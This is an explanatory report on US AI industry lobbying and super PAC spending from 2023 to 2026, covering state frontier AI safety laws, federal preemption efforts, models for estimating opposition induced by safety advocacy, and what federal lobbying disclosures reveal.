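# AI industry lobbying and super PAC spending as a measure of backlash to AI safety advocacy, 2023 to 2026

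## AI safety laws and the industry's entry into politics since 2023

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies in the United States, their executives and their investors have spent fast-growing sums on politics since 2023. They pay lobbyists to influence Congress and state legislatures, and since 2025 they have also paid for election advertising. Over the same years, nonprofit groups have campaigned for laws to prevent the most serious accidents and misuses of AI, and California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws. Some people who fund or study these campaigns suspect that they provoked part of the industry's spending, and want to count that part as a downside of the campaigns. Whether they can do so depends on what the laws require, what kinds of political spending the industry does, and the order of events.

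### What safety advocates want

Safety advocacy is organised effort to win laws or rules that reduce severe risks from advanced AI. California's 2025 statute calls such a risk "catastrophic" and defines it as the risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage (bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Safety advocacy as defined here does not cover rules about deepfakes, copyright, chatbots for children or the electricity that data centres use, although AI companies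 lobby on those subjects too.

Advocates have fairly consistently asked that developers of the largest models publish and follow a plan for how they test for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find any. They also want developers to tell the government when something goes badly wrong and to leave employees free to report dangers. More demanding versions add outside audits or a legal ban on releasing dangerous models. Before California's law, oversight of the most advanced models rested largely on voluntary commitments, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*.

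The groups behind the bills are small compared with the AI companies. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of a research nonprofit in San Francisco, co-sponsored California's first attempt at an AI safety law. Encode Justice, which began as a youth organisation, and the Secure AI Project, a policy group, sponsored the second. Economic Security California Action, which works mainly on economic policy, backed both.

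Donations pay for most of this work, and donors have other uses for their money. A cost-effectiveness estimate calculates how much good a donor should expect from a given amount of advocacy spending. The simplest version multiplies the increase in a law's chance of passing by the value of the harm the law would prevent, then divides by the campaign's cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that a $2 million campaign raises a bill's chances from 20 to 25 per cent, and that the law would prevent $1 billion in harm. The expected benefit is 0.05 × $1 billion, or $50 million, which is $25 for each dollar of advocacy. Every input is a guess, and the simple version leaves out how opponents respond.

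### Lobbying and election spending

Lobbying is paid work to persuade people who already hold office. A lobbyist meets a senator's staff, explains what a clause would do to a client's business, and suggests other wording. Federal law does not limit spending on lobbying, but the Lobbying Disclosure Act requires lobbying firms and organisations that employ lobbyists to file disclosure reports every quarter. States have their own rules.

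Federal law bars corporations from giving money to candidates for Congress and caps what individuals may give. Since two court decisions in 2010, *Citizens United v. FEC* and *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, there has been no federal limit on independent expenditures, which are money that a person or group spends to support or oppose a candidate without coordinating with any campaign. This money is usually spent through a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but must disclose its donors and may not coordinate with candidates. For example, a super PAC can buy $1 million of television advertising against a candidate but cannot give money to the candidate's opponent.

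A 501(c)(4) group, named after a section of the tax code, is a nonprofit that can do political work without publicly disclosing its donors. It can lobby freely and run issue advertisements, as long as election campaigning is not its main activity. It can also give to a super PAC, whose filing then lists the group but not the group's donors. Public records of election money therefore have a gap that is mostly absent from records of a single company's lobbying.

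Lobbying and super PAC spending should also be interpreted differently. A company's lobbying report lists the bills and subjects its lobbyists worked on. A super PAC's advertisement for or against a candidate may not mention AI, and the candidate may never vote on an AI bill.

### From ChatGPT to the California veto

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by the following spring Congress was holding hearings on AI. On 16 May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the government should create an agency to license the most capable models. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published an outline for a law centred on an independent licensing body. Congress enacted neither proposal. The best-known company in the field had asked for licensing, which is evidence against the view that AI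 companies came to Washington only to fight off safety advocates.

The contest then moved to the states. In 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. Developers would have had to adopt safety protocols before training, including a means of shutting the model down, hire outside auditors, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a model caused death or damage, its developer could have owed up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30 per cent for a repeat offence.

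Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Elon Musk and the AI developer Anthropic gave it cautious support, as Axios reported in *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The legislature passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to using size as the test. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. But he accepted the bill's aim and agreed with Wiener that the state could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting. He asked a group of academics, led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to work out what California should do instead.

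After the veto, Wiener's office issued a statement in which Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which sponsored the bill, said that the legislation had "inspired a national movement for action on AI safety".

### The Senate vote of July 2025

Companies that dislike state laws can ask Congress for preemption, a federal law or rule that overrides state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill, which included a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. The moratorium was the top priority for large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025), and the White House's technology advisers supported it. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

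The Senate's 99-1 vote to strike the moratorium on state AI regulation was a heavy defeat for the industry, but safety advocates can claim only part of the credit. Catastrophic risk was one concern among many, and probably not the one that moved most senators. The Republicans who broke with their party worried about deepfake videos, jobs and states' rights, The Markup reported in *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat who co-sponsored the amendment with the Republican Marsha Blackburn, spoke of robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving vehicles in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

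### Three state laws

California acted first, when Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after his veto. The law covers developers of frontier models, meaning models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. All of these developers must report critical safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

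SB 53 requires much less of developers than SB 1047 would have. It sets no standard for safety plans and does not forbid the release of a dangerous model. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators also met objections by dropping independent audits, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic supported the amended bill. Two trade groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, were still on record against it, and three more, including TechNet, opposed it unless it was amended further. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

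New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing its text with California's wording. Legislators negotiated some stronger measures back into the bill, as Route Fifty reported in *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The act requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, file disclosures with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

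Illinois went further than either. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply. However, a company could pass the audit by writing a weak framework and following it fully, as Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, pointed out to Dougherty (2026) in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*.

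OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315. OpenAI told an Illinois Senate committee that the federal government was well placed to lead on frontier safety, but that matching laws in Illinois, California and New York could help set a national direction. TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without a national standard. The bill passed the Illinois House unanimously, and only five senators voted against it. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 less than two years before. The company may have changed its mind, or it may have found the newer kind of law acceptable because SB 315 has no equivalent of the earlier bill's ban on releasing a dangerous model.

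The following details of the three laws come from the California committee's analysis, Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

| Law | Signed | In force | Incident reports due | Annual outside audit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days | No | $1 million |
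| New York RAISE Act | 19 December 2025; final version 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | No | $1 million; $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | 72 hours | Yes | $1 million; $3 million for later violations |

Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market. A company that must comply in all three has little reason to behave differently elsewhere, so the laws nearly set a national standard without an act of Congress.

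### The return of preemption

Federal efforts to preempt state AI laws continued after the Senate vote. Late in 2025 Republican leaders in the House looked for a way to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, but gave up in early December. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". The order could not repeal state AI laws, but it directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the order.

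In 2026 the proposals in Congress changed, pairing limits on state AI laws with safety requirements for developers. On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. In exchange, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. One safety group thought the offer too small, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft in September, covered by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, went further. It would place a duty of care on AI companies, legally requiring them to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. It would also let the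 federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws.

The 2025 moratorium would have removed state rules without replacing them. Both 2026 drafts would replace state rules with federal ones, and the Senate draft includes a power over releases that no state has enacted. A company that lobbies for "a federal framework" in 2026 could therefore be seeking safety rules that are weaker than the states' rules, stronger, or just uniform nationwide.

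### The price of winning?

Spending on AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). In August 2025, AI executives and investors launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs and a nonprofit. The network supports one national framework in place of state rules, as Stan (2026) reported in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*. By the launch, the Senate had rejected the moratorium and New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, but no governor had signed a frontier safety law.

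The industry's political spending rose as safety advocates began to win. That timing is consistent with the view that the advocates' success prompted the spending, but it fits other explanations nearly as well, because the companies were also growing very fast in those years and had chips, copyright and energy to lobby about.

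## What the opposition term in a cost-effectiveness estimate measures

In a cost-effectiveness estimate that accounts for opponents, the opposition term represents what they do and the harm it causes. Opposing money can enter the estimate both as a condition advocates face and as a cost of their advocacy, but the two amounts differ. An analyst who uses the same amount for both will blame advocates for money that companies would have spent anyway.

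### Opposition as a condition and as a cost

In an extended version of the earlier invented example, a $2 million campaign raises a safety bill's chances of passing from 20 to 25 per cent, and companies spend $10 million to defeat it.

The $10 million lowers the bill's chances whatever the companies' motives. One company may fear the cost of complying, while another may want to defeat the bill's sponsor because of an unrelated tax. A forecaster who puts the chances at 20 or 25 per cent should already have allowed for all this money. In the estimate, opposition is a condition the campaign works under, like public opinion or the date the legislative session ends.

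Opposition counts against safety advocacy only if the advocacy caused it. Suppose companies would have spent $8 million of the $10 million even without safety advocacy, because legislators were proposing AI rules of their own. That $8 million is baseline opposition. The other $2 million is induced opposition, which happened only because of safety advocacy. Advocates still have to overcome the full $10 million.

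Public filings give totals that mix opposition with everything else a company wants from government. Getting from such a total to induced opposition takes two multiplications:

*I = S × o × r*

Here *S* is reported spending, *o* is the share of it that opposes safety rules, and *r* is the share of the opposing money that companies would not have spent without safety advocacy. Their product, *I*, is induced opposition. If the companies in the example reported $40 million of political spending, with *o* at 0.25 and *r* at 0.2, they spent $10 million against safety rules. The advocacy induced $2 million of that, so counting the full $40 million as backlash would overstate it by a factor of 20.

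Induced opposition then enters the estimate as a deduction:

*Net value = G − I × h*

*G* is the expected gain from the campaign and *h* is the harm each dollar of induced opposition does. In the example, *G* is $50 million and the campaign induced $2 million of opposition, so its net value is $50 million minus $2 million times *h*. The opposition would cancel the gain if each dollar of it did $25 of harm.

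Spending records are not enough to estimate *h*. A dollar of lobbying might change nothing, weaken a clause, or help kill a bill that would have passed. A dollar of election advertising might defeat a candidate or frighten legislators it did not target. Estimating these effects requires evidence about votes and legislators' behaviour, so *h* has no numerical value here.

An analyst using this formula can easily count the same harm twice. Suppose the campaign would have raised the bill's chances from 20 to 28 per cent if opponents had not reacted, and their reaction brought the figure down to 25. The analyst can start from the 8-point gain and subtract 3 points for induced opposition, or start from the 5-point gain, which already reflects that opposition. In the second case, *h* should cover only harm elsewhere, such as to other bills, other candidates or later years.

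*G* and *I* also have to cover the same advocacy. If *S* is a whole industry's spending for a year, then *I* is the reaction to everything safety groups did, and attributing all of it to one $2 million campaign would make that campaign look far worse than it was.

### Two estimates for one congressional campaign

In October 2025 Eric Neyman, who writes about political donations, published an estimate of the value of donating to Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was starting a campaign for Congress. The estimate includes a reaction from opponents. Neyman first estimated how much a donation would raise Bores's chance of winning and then how much good a win would do.

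According to Michael Dickens (2025) in *Epistemic Spot Check*, extra money matters only if the election is close, so its value depends on how likely a close result is, how many votes would change it, and what each vote costs. Neyman put the chance that Bores would lose the Democratic primary by fewer than 1,000 votes at 1.6 per cent, and guessed that $300 of advertising would win one more vote. On those figures, $300,000 would buy 1,000 votes and add 1.6 percentage points to the chance of winning, or about $190,000 per point. Neyman thought early money was worth more because it attracts endorsements, so he divided the cost per point by 2.5 for donations on the day the campaign began and by 2 for the rest of 2025, which gave about $75,000 and $95,000.

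For the second half, Neyman estimated that electing Bores would reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster, by about 1 in 5,000. He multiplied four guesses:

- the risk differs by 5 percentage points depending on whether the US government makes wise or unwise decisions about AI;
- Congress accounts for 10 per cent of the importance of those decisions;
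- Bores would make Congress 2 per cent better on AI;
- the result should be doubled, because Bores might do as much good again outside Congress, for instance in a cabinet post.

Neyman's treatment of opponents is close to the formula above. He gave the industry's new super PAC an 80 per cent chance of entering the race even if Bores raised very little. This is baseline opposition, and he did not attribute it to donors. He guessed that if Bores raised an extra $1 million on the first day, a super PAC that was going to enter anyway would spend about $300,000 more. He added a 5 per cent chance that the extra money would bring in a super PAC that would otherwise have stayed out, which would spend about $2 million. The expected reaction is therefore $240,000 plus $100,000, or 34 cents of induced opposition for each dollar donated.

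To estimate *h*, Neyman counted a super PAC's dollar as a quarter as powerful as a dollar donated early, because it does less to attract endorsements and the super PAC cannot coordinate with a candidate. A quarter of 34 cents is 8.5 cents, so the reaction would undo 8.5 per cent of a donation's effect. He rounded this up to 10 per cent, which raised his final prices to about $85,000 and $105,000 per percentage point.

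The 10 per cent deduction covers only harm to Bores's own chances. Neyman noted that money spent against Bores was money the super PAC could not spend against someone else, which made the deduction slightly too large. The deduction also doesn't account for the super PAC looking powerful if Bores lost or weak if he won.

Dickens rebuilt the first half of the model in Squiggle, a programming language for calculating with ranges, and replaced most of Neyman's single figures with ranges. This gave a 50 per cent interval, a range with an even chance of containing the true figure, of $36,000 to $380,000 per percentage point. Dickens estimated that Neyman's own interval for donations later in 2025 would have been about $49,000 to $210,000. Dickens thought that a 10 per cent deduction for opponents' reaction was too small but had no evidence for a better number, so used a range centred on 10 per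 cent. Dickens wrote that the deduction and the multiplier for early money were "completely made up". They were the second and third most important of the model's seven inputs, after the cost of a vote.

Super PACs can use independent expenditures to advertise directly for or against particular candidates. Dickens discounts super PAC money partly on the mistaken assumption that they cannot. Correcting this would raise the estimated harm of each opposing dollar and increase the deduction, though Neyman's factor of a quarter did not depend on that assumption.

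Neyman revised the estimate in *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, two months before the primary of 23 June 2026. He now expected a $3,500 donation to win about five votes, down from the roughly twelve implied by the original figures, partly because outside groups were spending much more on the race than he had foreseen. Leading the Future had by then spent about $2.5 million on advertisements attacking Bores, and Michael Bloomberg had promised $5 million to support a rival, Micah Lasher. Bloomberg's money made the race harder for Bores whether or not it had anything to do with AI, so the estimate should account for it. But it would count as backlash to safety advocacy only if the advocacy had prompted it.

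The update also shows why *h* is hard to estimate. Neyman had raised Bores's chance of winning from 20 to 30 per cent, and he believed the attacks had helped by bringing favourable press coverage. Within the race, *h* may therefore have been negative. But Neyman's acquaintances in Washington told him that members of Congress were being advised to avoid pro-safety positions in case Leading the Future attacked them too. That account is second-hand and hard to check. If it is right, the advertisements that may have helped Bores also harmed the cause, and a single value for *h* would have to average the two effects.

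### Counteractive lobbying

Neyman's 34 cents was a guess about one race. More generally, donors deciding whether to give more need to know how much an opponent adds when advocates add another dollar. The formula gives a total, but the effect of the next dollar may be quite different from the average.

Political scientists use the term counteractive lobbying for lobbying that aims to cancel out an opponent's. *Counteractive Lobbying* (Austen-Smith and Wright, 1994) argues that lobbyists sometimes spend time on legislators who already agree with them in order to stop the other side from winning those legislators over.

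In their formal model, as Hall and Deardorff (2006) explain in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, both sides lobby hardest when a legislator is undecided, with one side trying to persuade and the other to counteract. Neither side lobbies a legislator who is very unlikely to change position. If the same holds for AI bills, advocacy would provoke the most opposition when it makes the result uncertain. A campaign that turned a hopeless bill into a close contest would draw more counter-lobbying than an equally expensive campaign for a bill that was already safe.

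Hall and Deardorff doubt that lobbyists behave this way. The research they review finds that lobbyists concentrate on their allies, avoid their enemies and seldom lobby the undecided, whereas in the model they lobby undecided legislators most and their closest allies not at all. Hall and Deardorff propose that lobbying is mainly a subsidy, in which lobbyists give friendly legislators information and labour so that they can do more of what they already wanted to do. If Hall and Deardorff are right, an AI company might pay for much of the same work in Congress whether or not safety groups were active, and *r* would be low, though not necessarily zero, since allies need more help when they face opposition.

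Evidence from other fields suggests that groups do react to each other. Solowiej and Collins (2009), in *Counteractive Lobbying in the U.S. Supreme Court*, studied amicus curiae briefs, which are arguments that outside groups submit in a case, from 1953 to 2001 and found strong support for the theory of counteractive lobbying. *The Dynamics of Interest Representation at the U.S. Supreme Court* calls the wider research mixed. It cites surveys in which groups were more likely to lobby where their opponents were active, and a study by Hansen and Mitchell in which corporate political activity rose in response to unions. It also notes that groups may gather where their opponents are because a visible enemy makes it easier to recruit supporters, so two sides active on the same issue are not necessarily trying to counter each other.

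### A simple contest model

Quantifying the reaction requires a model. In economics, a contest is a situation in which rivals spend resources to affect who wins. Corchón's *The theory of contests* traces the subject to work by Gordon Tullock and Anne Krueger on rent-seeking, the pursuit of gains through government favour, and by Gary Becker on lobbying.

In Tullock's simplest version, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Let *P* be the total pressure for regulation, measured in dollars, and let *x* be what the opponent spends. Let *V* be the stake, the amount the opponent would lose if the regulation passed. The opponent's chance of winning is *x*/(*x* + *P*), so its expected benefit, after paying for the campaign, is:

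*V* × *x*/(*x* + *P*) − *x*

The opponent should keep spending until one more dollar brings in exactly one dollar of expected benefit. Taking the derivative with respect to *x* and setting it to zero gives *VP*/(*x* + *P*)² = 1, and rearranging gives the best level of spending:

*x* = √(*VP*) − *P*

This is the only best response as long as there is some pressure to respond to. *Best-Response Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* (2023) derives the same property for a wider family of contests. If *P* is larger than *V*, the opponent should spend nothing.

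The table shows what happens when advocates add $10 million of pressure at different starting points, with the stake set at $1 billion. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from AI politics.

| Pressure for regulation rises | Opponent's best spending before | Opponent's best spending after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| From $10 million to $20 million | $90 million | $121 million | about +$31 million |
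| From $40 million to $50 million | $160 million | $174 million | about +$14 million |
| From $100 million to $110 million | $216 million | $222 million | about +$5 million |
| From $400 million to $410 million | $232 million | $230 million | about −$2 million |

The opponent reacts most strongly to the first advocates, adding more than $3 for each new dollar of pressure at the top of the table, about nine times Neyman's guess for the Bores race. The reaction shrinks as *P* grows, reaches zero when *P* is a quarter of *V* ($250 million here), and is negative beyond that. The opponent's spending therefore rises and then falls, in the "inverted U" that *Strategically equivalent contests* describes for two-player contests of this kind.

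The hump arises because extra pressure puts more of the opponent's stake at risk, which makes defence more worthwhile, but also makes each dollar of defence a smaller share of both sides' total spending, which makes defence less effective. The added risk matters more while the opponent outspends the pressure against it, so the opponent responds to extra pressure by spending more. Once the pressure exceeds its spending, the loss of effectiveness matters more and the opponent starts to spend less.

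Advocacy can succeed even if it provokes a large reaction. When pressure rises from $10 million to $20 million, the chance of regulation would go from 10 to 18 per cent if the opponent spent no more. After the opponent adds its $31 million, the chance is 14 per cent. The reaction removes about half of the gain, even though it costs the opponent three times the advocates' extra $10 million. Once the opponent has made its best response, the chance of regulation is √(*P*/*V*), which always rises with *P*. In this model, induced opposition can therefore shrink a campaign's gain on its own bill but cannot reverse it. The advocacy could do net harm only if the extra opposing money did damage elsewhere.

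### What the model assumes

*P* is pressure from every source, including unions, parents' groups and worried voters as well as safety advocates. If other groups already exerted $200 million of pressure, a safety campaign that added $10 million would lead the opponent to spend only about $1 million more. The senators who voted down the 2025 moratorium were concerned about deepfakes, jobs and states' rights, so the pressure from other sources may well be large, but no filing records it.

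The model treats the opponent as a single body that knows its stake and can raise any sum it wants. Real companies can rely on one another to spend. If the $1 billion stake were split among several firms that each considered only its own share, the firm with the most to lose would do all the spending. If that firm had $300 million at stake, raising pressure from $10 million to $20 million would draw about $13 million in additional opposition spending instead of $31 million. A trade association or shared super PAC could bring the figure back up by letting companies pool their money.

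The model also assumes that the opponent takes *P* as fixed. In practice, advocates may respond to the opponent's response, and donors on both sides may spend now to discourage the other side later. As Neyman understood it, Leading the Future aimed to make an example of Bores in his race, and a model of one contest at a time leaves out that motive.

The results depend most on the rule that converts money into a chance of winning, and economists use several. *Difference-Form Persuasion Contests* (Skaperdas, Toukan and Vaidya, 2015) studies contests in which two sides try to persuade an audience. In one type, neither side's best spending depends on what its rival spends, so induced opposition would be zero. *Interest Group Influence on Policy Proposals and Passage* (Bos, 2025) models the passage of a bill as an all-pay contest, in which the higher bidder wins and the loser does not get its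 money back. In such a contest, an opponent who could see *P* before acting would spend just over *P*, matching the advocates dollar for dollar until *P* reached *V*, and would then spend nothing.

Even the direction of the industry's reaction can depend on the formula used to model the contest. Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, show that in every contest of Tullock's type, more effort by the side that is ahead makes the other side's effort less effective. This effect, which they call suppression, follows from the formula regardless of what happens in real politics. They analyse a different formula that also allows the reverse, which they call empowerment. Under empowerment, an industry that was far ahead would respond to extra advocacy by spending less.

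Sorokin and Matros suggest that which of the two cases applies to an election depends on what media outlets, donors and other go-betweens want. Go-betweens who want favours from the eventual winner side with whoever is ahead, so the trailing side's money buys less. If they want an audience, a big lead makes scrutiny of the leader more valuable, and the trailing side's money buys more. In Neyman's account, the Bores race looks more like the second case, because spending by a rich super PAC gave reporters a reason to write about the candidate it was attacking.

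## Federal lobbying reports and what they show

The quarterly reports that companies and lobbying firms file under the Lobbying Disclosure Act are the main source for *S*, the reported spending in the formula for induced opposition. They are much less useful for estimating *o*, the share of spending that opposes safety rules, because filers do not say how much they spent on each issue or which side they took.

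### Who files and what they count

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, a person is a lobbyist for a client if they make more than one lobbying contact on the client's behalf and spend at least 20 per cent of their time for that client on lobbying over any three months. A lobbying contact is a communication with a member of Congress, a congressional aide or a senior executive-branch official. An organisation that employs such a person must register once it spends, or expects to spend, more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. A lobbying firm registers separately for each client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter.

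Some paid persuasion does not meet these tests. The *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), from the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House, gives the example of a law firm with two lawyers working for one client. One contacts officials but spends only 15 per cent of her time for the client on lobbying. The other spends 25 per cent of his time for the client on lobbying but contacts no officials. Neither counts as a lobbyist, so the firm does not have to register, however much the client pays.

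Registered lobbying firms and organisations with their own lobbyists file a report within 20 days of the end of each quarter. Firms report their income from each client, and organisations report their expenses. Both give good-faith estimates rounded to the nearest $10,000.

An organisation's lobbying expenses cover more than its lobbyists' salaries. If a chief executive flies to Washington to meet an official, the expenses include the ticket, a share of the executive's pay, and the time of the assistant who prepared the talking points. The organisation must also include everything it pays to outside lobbying firms and the part of its trade-association dues that the association spends on lobbying. The outside firms report the same fees as income, so the same money can appear in two reports even when everyone files correctly.

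Companies can choose between two accounting methods. Method A uses the Lobbying Disclosure Act's definition of lobbying. Method C uses the tax code's definition, which covers fewer executive-branch officials but adds state lobbying and grassroots lobbying (campaigns that urge the public to contact officials). A company that uses Method C may not subtract those extra costs. Anthropic uses Method A and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, uses Method C, so their totals are not strictly comparable. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation that publishes a database of the filings, cautions that some organisations also include costs that do not belong there, such as state lobbying or legal work.

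### Issues without dollar figures

Below the total, filers show what they lobbied on by choosing one or more general issue codes, such as CPI for the computer industry or CPT for copyright, patents and trademarks. Under each code, they describe the specific matters in their own words, list the chambers and agencies they contacted, and name the lobbyists who worked on that issue.

The descriptions vary widely in detail. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 lists $890,000 and three codes. The entire description under the computer industry code is "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright". It names no bill and does not show whether OpenAI's lobbyists discussed safety rules.

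Anthropic disclosed more in its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter of 2026. It used seven codes, and its description under the computer industry code runs to 25 lines, many of them naming a bill. But it repeated those lines under the science and technology code, and it did not say whether it supported or opposed any of the bills.

Some websites divide the total among issues anyway. Congress.wiki's *Anthropic, PBC* splits each filing's amount evenly across the issues listed in it. An even split of Anthropic's second-quarter report, which lists seven issue codes, would put about $281,000 on each. Health care, with one line of description and three lobbyists, would get as much as the computer industry, with 25 lines and seven lobbyists. The result would depend mainly on how many codes Anthropic's staff chose to fill in.

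### Spending that the reports miss

Firms can earn fees for advice without disclosing them. The defence company TurbineOne works with the lobbying firm Forbes Tate Partners on how to talk about AI, but Forbes Tate is not registered to lobby for it, so its fees from TurbineOne do not appear in any lobbying report. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, which describes the arrangement, says the total spent on AI influence is impossible to quantify because so much of it goes to advisory firms, public relations companies and in-house staff.

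The reports also omit most spending on public campaigns. The official guidance gives the example of a company that wants a bypass built and pays for advertisements asking residents to contact their representatives. Under Method A, the company reports what it spent producing its lobbying plan but not what it paid for the advertising space. Method A also excludes ordinary state lobbying.

Trade associations file under their own names. A member company appears on an association's filing only if it gives more than $5,000 in a quarter towards lobbying and takes an active part in directing it. Even then, the association can often refer to a list of members on its website instead. Associations also do much work that the act does not count as lobbying. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a study for the consumer group Public Citizen, gives the example of the Data Center Coalition,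 whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic. A consulting firm run by a former chairman of the federal energy regulator represents the coalition in negotiations over a regional electricity market's rules. Those negotiations can matter as much to a data centre's owner as a bill in Congress, but the firm's work on them does not appear in lobbying data.

### Spending by six companies

The table shows reported federal lobbying spending, in millions of dollars, for three companies that focus mainly on AI and three technology companies with broader businesses. A dash means the sources below give no figure for that period.

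| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.26 | 1.76 | just under 3 | 1.02 | 1.20 |
| Anthropic | 0.28 | 0.72 | 3.13 | 1.56 | 1.97 |
| Nvidia | – | 0.64 | 4.9 | 1.29 | 1.25 |
| Meta | – | – | 26.29 | 7.1 | 5.99 |
| Google (as Alphabet) | – | – | – | 4.13 | 5.3 |
| Microsoft | – | – | – | about 2 | about 3 |

Anthropic's figures from 2024 to early 2026 come from its own reports, as listed on LegiList, a website that republishes federal filings. Techcom's *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* gives the 2023 figures and OpenAI's for 2024, and *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* gives Nvidia's for 2024 and 2025. The 2025 figures for OpenAI and Meta come from Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*, which summarises a count by Issue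 One, a group that campaigns on money in politics.

*Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (Munis, 2026) provides most of the first-quarter figures for 2026, and Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) provides most of the second-quarter figures. Nvidia's first-quarter figure is from its filing. Microsoft's first-quarter figure is its half-year total of about $5 million minus its second-quarter spending.

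OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about eleven times as much on federal lobbying in 2025 as in 2023, mostly because they spent so little in 2023. OpenAI registered its own lobbyists only in October 2023. Anthropic filed its first report as an employer of lobbyists for the first quarter of 2024, so its 2023 figure must consist of fees to outside firms. Each company's annual spending rose by less than $3 million between 2023 and 2025. Spending has kept growing since, and Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

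Nvidia's reported lobbying spending rose nearly eightfold from 2024 to 2025, but some of that rise may be due to the reporting rules. Until Nvidia registered as an employer of lobbyists, effective 31 March 2025, only its outside firms' fees were on record. Since then, its reports have also had to include staff time and overheads and, under Method C, any state or grassroots lobbying. Its quarterly spending in the first half of 2026 was close to its 2025 average of about $1.2 million.

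Meta spends far more on lobbying than any of the three AI companies, but its spending has been falling from a 2025 average of about $6.6 million a quarter. In the first quarter of 2026 it spent about $900,000 less than a year earlier. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta spent about 15 per cent less in the second quarter than in the first. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that it spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, still the most of any large technology company.

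Changes in Meta's lobbying spending can easily hide changes at the AI companies in a combined total. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together raised their spending by $590,000, and both set records, while Meta cut its own by $1.1 million. An analyst who looked only at the industry's total might wrongly conclude that AI companies had lost interest in Washington.

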